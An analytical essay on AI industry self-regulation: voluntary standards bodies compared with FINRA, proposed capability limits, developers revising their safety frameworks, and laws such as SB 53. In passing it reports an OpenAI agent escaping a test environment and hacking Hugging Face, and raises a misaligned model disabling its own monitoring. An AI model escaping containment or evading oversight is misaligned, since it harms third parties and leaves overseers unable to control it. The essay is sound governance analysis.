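FINRA's powers don't guarantee that it notices wrongdoing. In 2009 a committee of its board found that FINRA had missed opportunities to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, despite warnings from several sources. An AI industry body with all the same powers could still miss violations if its examiners didn't know what to look for.

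### What a voluntary authority would lack

| | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six developers | Six companies, including the chip maker Nvidia | Three founders, other members undecided | More than 3,000 brokers |
| Rule | Entry criteria and an agreement to share warnings | Four layers of control | Standards still to come | Detailed rules, mostly with SEC approval |
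| Detection | No monitor named | Company's own team and an auditor it hires | Certified auditors, perhaps its own tests | Examiners who can demand records and testimony |
| Judgment | No published procedure | Company's own board committee | Undecided | Hearing panel, with appeals to the SEC and courts |
| Penalty | None published | None | None published | Fines, suspension, expulsion and individual bars |
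| Cost of leaving | Loss of shared warnings | Political displeasure | Unknown | Loss of most brokerage business |

The authority's founders could write some of the missing powers into a contract. Members could agree in advance to pay fines, let auditors see unreleased models and stay answerable for two years after resigning. They could also leave a large deposit with the authority so that it could collect fines without suing. Such promises are routine in commercial contracts and would make the authority much stronger than the Frontier Model Forum.

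But a contract can't make a company join, and the founders would have to accept terms that might seriously harm them. It can also compel only members, so a former employee who knew that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result could ignore the authority's questions.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model. Skipping a 30-day review would gain it up to $600 million in sales. The authority would certainly notice, since the release is public, so *p*, the chance of detection, is 1. Even if the authority always expelled a developer that did this (*q* = 1), expulsion would have to cost the developer more than $600 million to deter it.

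Under the second stage of Hassabis's plan, an expelled developer would have lost the American market for its new model. Losing a seat on a voluntary body wouldn't normally have such serious consequences, though it might if large customers or insurers refused to deal with the developer. When the founders went ahead without the government, they lost the part of the plan that made expulsion a serious penalty.

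The authority's small size is another weakness. If the three founders split the costs equally, the authority would lose a third of its budget by expelling one. Google is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it would have a stake in any case against Anthropic. If the founders' representatives judged cases, an accused founder would help judge its own case, and one of the other two might be its shareholder. The authority would need outside judges whom the companies couldn't remove over an unwelcome ruling.

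### Supporters and critics of the plan

Hassabis defends industry funding by arguing that the body would need a lot of money to attract the best technical people and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. This is hard to dispute, given how much developers pay their researchers. A poorly funded public tester could miss most of the important problems, even if it were independent.

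Common standards also help a developer that wants to be careful. A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to its competitors, but caution is less of a disadvantage when they all face the same tests. The Council on Foreign Relations article, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, accepts that a body like FINRA, answering to the SEC, could be a reasonable solution to this problem.

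Some supporters of self-regulation don't want the government to go much further than it has. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the White House accord a positive step in many ways, but one that left questions unanswered. A voluntary body can also change its tests quickly when a new kind of model appears, which legislators rarely manage.

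Critics who want public oversight doubt that developers will pay for findings that reflect badly on them. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry representatives, but public representatives can also develop conflicts of interest.

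As a remedy, the article proposes that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use. This would direct the companies' money to where it is most needed and keep it away from the definitions they would most like to influence. Under the reported plan for the Standards Authority, by contrast, three developers would create the body that writes the standards.

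Access to models matters as much as money. Developers currently decide, for each release, whether to give an outside evaluator access under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator that expects to lose access if it is critical has a reason to soften its findings. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the system.

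The authority would have good reasons to keep many of its findings from testing frontier models secret, a problem FINRA never had. Publishing a finding that a model can help build a weapon may itself be dangerous, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Outsiders already struggled to tell whether the NAI and CREST were being lenient, and secrecy would make this even harder with the authority. It could reduce the problem by publishing figures on breaches and penalties without describing the dangerous capability.

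Other critics want stronger laws. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. The developers' history gives these critics some support. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted a body with federal oversight and turned to a private one when that plan stalled. That makes it less likely that they chose self-regulation to escape the government, but it also suggests that they saw value in government backing, which the new plan lacks.

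Others worry that the authority would protect the largest companies. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would serve. Cohere competes with these developers, so both sides have an interest in the answer. 李 reports similar fears that the authority would become a barrier to developers of open-source models, who might have no part in writing its standards.

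These critics are right to worry about costs. A month of testing and an expensive audit would be trivial for Google but could ruin a small company. A threshold high enough to cover only the most capable models would exempt most small developers. But the authority would set that threshold, and its founders would gain if it were low enough to cover a fast-growing competitor.

A voluntary authority can exclude companies from the market only if others take it seriously. As customers and governments start to rely on it, its penalties would begin to work, but it would also become more dangerous to competitors and more constrained by the law on boycotts. FINRA could harm small firms in the same way, and the main protection against this is the SEC's power to reject FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties. The fear of a cartel is therefore as much an argument for government supervision as against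 a strong authority.

### Agreed limits on capability

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more demanding agreement. Developers would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. Before going past each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

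The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the words that actually appear the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the first word of a two-word passage a probability of 1/4 and the second 1/16. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the square root of 64, which is 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

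A number like this leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerous capability". It still needs careful rules, since every developer would have to use the same passages and split them into words the same way.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but was sceptical of the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A developer could use this to make a model much better at hacking or research, and so more dangerous, without improving its text prediction enough to exceed the limit.

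None of the existing bodies could enforce such a limit. The Frontier Model Forum has no published procedure for penalties, and the accord relies on each company's board. The Standards Authority is the most natural candidate because testing would be part of its work, but it would have to examine unreleased models that developers use internally, since a model could exceed the limit months before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Somebody would also have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Competitors would be poor judges because they might want to hold a rival back, or to approve weak safeguards so that they could use the same ones.

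Without an enforcer, the main penalty for crossing the limit would be that the other developers stopped observing it too. This could deter a company that values the agreement. But the other developers would have to carry out the threat by building the more capable systems that the limit was meant to delay, and a company that thought it was well ahead might not be deterred. A government that could block the release of a model, or the training of the next one, could penalize the company without abandoning the limit.

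## What happens when an AI developer departs from its safety framework

A frontier AI developer makes its most detailed promises in its own safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

A safety framework leaves a company much freer than an association code does. A member of IAB can't rewrite IAB's code, and an outside monitor decides whether the member has broken it. An AI developer writes, interprets and can amend its own framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy,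 went through eight versions in less than three years.

A developer can depart from its safety framework by breaking a commitment, missing a deadline, or deleting a commitment before it applies. Critics often call the last two broken promises as well. Suppose a developer promises to test a model for hacking ability by June 1 and not to release it if it fails. If the model fails and the developer releases it anyway, it has broken the commitment. If it finishes the tests on June 4, it has missed a deadline, which may not matter much. If it deletes the promise in May because it expects the model to fail, it hasn't broken the commitment, but the public may end up with the same dangerous model.

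### Late tests at Anthropic and a late report at Google

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, according to the policy's online version history (Anthropic, 2026). It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they could have underestimated what the model could do.

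Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and nobody penalised it. Three days is trivial, and few outsiders would have noticed if Anthropic had kept quiet. But Anthropic itself found the breach, decided how serious it was and then relaxed the rule. NAI staff, by contrast, could not rewrite the code for the member they were reviewing.

Google's case is harder to classify. In March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models. It was also one of the 16 companies that agreed at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* recounts.

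In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. It had described the first release as experimental, which is a weak excuse because the public could already use the model. But the White House commitment gave no deadline for the report, so Google could be late by any sensible standard without clearly breaking its promise.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

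Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, removed that language.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

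Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic rewrote its promise, and there is no public evidence that it had already broken the old one. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, criticise the company for letting people believe the commitment was firmer.

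The timing is more awkward for Anthropic. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the required explanation. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the explanation would have covered.

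Anthropic had made a similar but smaller change before. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, the same month it began applying that standard to a model. Outsiders have good reason to suspect that cost was the motive when a company changes a rule just as complying is about to become expensive, whereas a change made years before the rule applies can simply mean that the company has learned something.

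Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better to admit that a commitment is unrealistic than to keep one the company won't follow. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

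The argument from honesty has some merit, but a company could use it to abandon almost any promise that became hard to keep. A commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when competitors don't pause, because that is when a company will most want to continue.

The consequences for Anthropic were reputational. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a group of critics signed a statement in November that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It fits the May 2025 footnote better, though Anthropic listed that change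 too.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Dropping the promise to pause is hard to reconcile with this, although signatories choose their own thresholds. Nobody was assigned to decide whether a signatory had broken the commitments.

No industry body, including the Frontier Model Forum, is publicly known to have ruled on Anthropic's rewrite, Google's late report or the complaints against OpenAI.

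### OpenAI and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to automate serious attacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of such models, meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might disable the monitoring meant to catch it.

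The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusation and was "confident" that it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's safety report on the model gives the complaint some support. In it, the company said it monitored internal use of the model, but not in real time. The monitoring therefore couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy the formal safeguards report that OpenAI's framework describes.

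OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The framework mentions long-range autonomy beside the disputed rule, in the column that explains the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards doesn't make it a condition. Under a separate table, OpenAI must also produce a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. The cybersecurity rule would add very little if it also applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is therefore better, although OpenAI's isn't absurd.

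OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is also uncertain. The company admitted that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI's safety report describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model didn't complete any of the simulated multi-stage attacks that an outside security firm gave it.

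If the framework were purely voluntary, OpenAI's interpretation would have settled whether the company had complied. Under California's new law on frontier AI, that question is for the state's attorney general and, eventually, a court. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it isn't publicly known to have brought a case since. OpenAI said that it would write its narrower reading into future versions of the framework, so conduct that may have broken the current version could clearly comply with a later one.

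### A model that may have reached the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule for models at its "Critical" level, such as those that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached this level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already had a serious accident in July, when one of its AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), officials from several states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that the environment was isolated.

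OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new rules.

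This was less than a full halt. OpenAI could argue that it had only preliminary evidence of a Critical model, or that its new safeguards were good enough for development to continue. OpenAI didn't make either argument or mention the halt clause in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought the clause applied. It did say it would revise the framework.

Even so, OpenAI accepted delays and costs, which is more than many association members have done to comply with a code. The framework may have influenced this decision, since the Critical rating triggered some of the extra monitoring. But the Hugging Face hack only weeks earlier would have given OpenAI a strong reason to slow down even without a framework.

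### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

Individual cases can't show how well developers keep their promises in general. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure this for the eight White House commitments, which 16 companies had made in 2023 and 2024. They scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed guide based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

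A zero here means a company hadn't shown it was doing what it promised. It might still have excellent security that it doesn't describe in public. OpenAI's high score also shows the limits of the method, because a company can publish a lot and still depart from what it publishes.

The simplest measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments is whether companies published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. On that count, at least four of the original 16 signatories hadn't published one a year after the deadline.

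Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the content of 12 frameworks in late 2025. They used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice from every other framework would still have scored 52 per cent. Most frameworks didn't specify how much risk was too much, or at what point the company would pause development.

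SaferAI graded what companies had written, so a developer could score poorly while following its framework perfectly. The low scores mean that many developers had promised so little that it would have been hard for them to break their promises. No comparable study of whether developers follow their frameworks is widely known, and most of the evidence for one would be inside the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on tests by the developers or by firms they choose.

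### Laws that penalise broken frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, says it turns developers' voluntary commitments into legal ones. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also can't make misleading statements about whether it complies.

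The developer must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

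The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale accidents or attacks. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which commits the developer to writing a safety framework, following it and giving it to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

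| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Reduce systemic risks, which signatories of the code do through a framework |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
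| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Penalties so far | None publicly known | None | None publicly known for general-purpose models |

The American penalties are tiny for the companies they cover. The hypothetical developer that could earn $20 million a day by skipping a review would need 72 minutes to earn California's maximum penalty for one violation. Even if it were penalized for several violations, it could still profit from skipping a safeguard that would delay a release by a week. If the model were the developer's only source of income, the European maximum would equal about 11 days of sales, which is enough to affect a decision.

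Violations are also hard to detect. SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether a company is following its framework, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The attorney general must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. The Midas Project found its evidence against OpenAI in documents the company had chosen to publish. A less candid safety report would have given the group much less evidence.

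SB 53 also misses some serious events. It didn't cover the Hugging Face hack (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because its definition of a reportable loss of control requires a death or injury. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that California had made a mistake by settling for a narrower law than the bill he proposed in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

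OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but after the hack it said the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). An expert quoted there suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

Legislators have proposed several stronger measures since October 2026. On November 18, California published a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom that called for emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors inside AI companies. It also recommended giving the state power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more powerful successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on the recommendations in January, according to Hashim and colleagues.

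The Assure Act, a Californian bill, followed in December. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that besides requiring auditors, the bill would cover more companies and extend the state's rules to the development of models. It would deal with two of SB 53's main weaknesses, because auditors could see conduct that a company doesn't publish, and the rules would apply before release, when some of the greatest risks arise.

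In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum for AI laws. Three other members of Congress announced a separate SAFE AI Act the same day. None of these proposals had become law by early December, so a developer in the United States still faces mainly California's penalties.

### Does liability make frameworks vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking specific promises has a reason to make fewer of them. SB 53 gives developers wide latitude to do so because, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law lets companies "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and requires them only to follow it and be honest about it.

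Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to SB 53 by writing a second framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This probably explains why the removal of the pause commitment in February raised no widely reported question under the law. Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments, but it mainly protects the commitments a company puts in its legal framework.

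OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the same purpose. OpenAI says this framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe, while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. Comparing the two shows what OpenAI was willing to promise under threat of a penalty.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
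| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of the public | Not covered since April 2025 | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
| Widespread internal use of a model with High hacking ability | Requires safeguards against misalignment | Requires "appropriate" mitigations |
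| A model with Critical hacking ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Development may continue if OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable |

The legal framework covers more kinds of harm than the voluntary one, but its commitments are weaker. It omits both the explicit duty to halt development and the rule that OpenAI was accused of breaking with GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general might still be able to use the voluntary framework, since SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But proving that a statement was misleading is harder than showing that a company skipped a safeguard it had promised.

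There is also good evidence that liability isn't the main cause of weak promises. OpenAI loosened its voluntary framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, or even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released something similar. Anthropic blamed competition and slow governments for the rewrite of its own framework, and had left its highest safety levels largely undefined since 2023. SaferAI's low scores also date from before the law took effect.

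The law sometimes made OpenAI cover more than its own Preparedness Framework did. In 2025, OpenAI removed AI persuasion from that framework and left it to other policies. Europe's code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI had to include it in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI also had to use California's much lower threshold for a catastrophe. Legislators can evidently get a developer to address a subject by naming it, even if they can't make the developer promise much.

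The two OpenAI documents are the best comparison available, but they come from one company, and a legal summary might be general for reasons other than fear of fines. No widely known study compares many developers' frameworks before and after SB 53. The evidence so far suggests that liability encourages companies to keep their most demanding promises in a separate voluntary document, where they are easier to change.

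California could reduce this incentive by requiring frameworks to state specifics, such as the result that would stop a release and the date by which the developer will publish its tests. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists the level of detail among the choices the state makes as it implements the law. Stricter requirements could lock in tests that soon become outdated, so the state would have to revise the requirements often. But a company that had to name a threshold couldn't avoid liability just by being vague.
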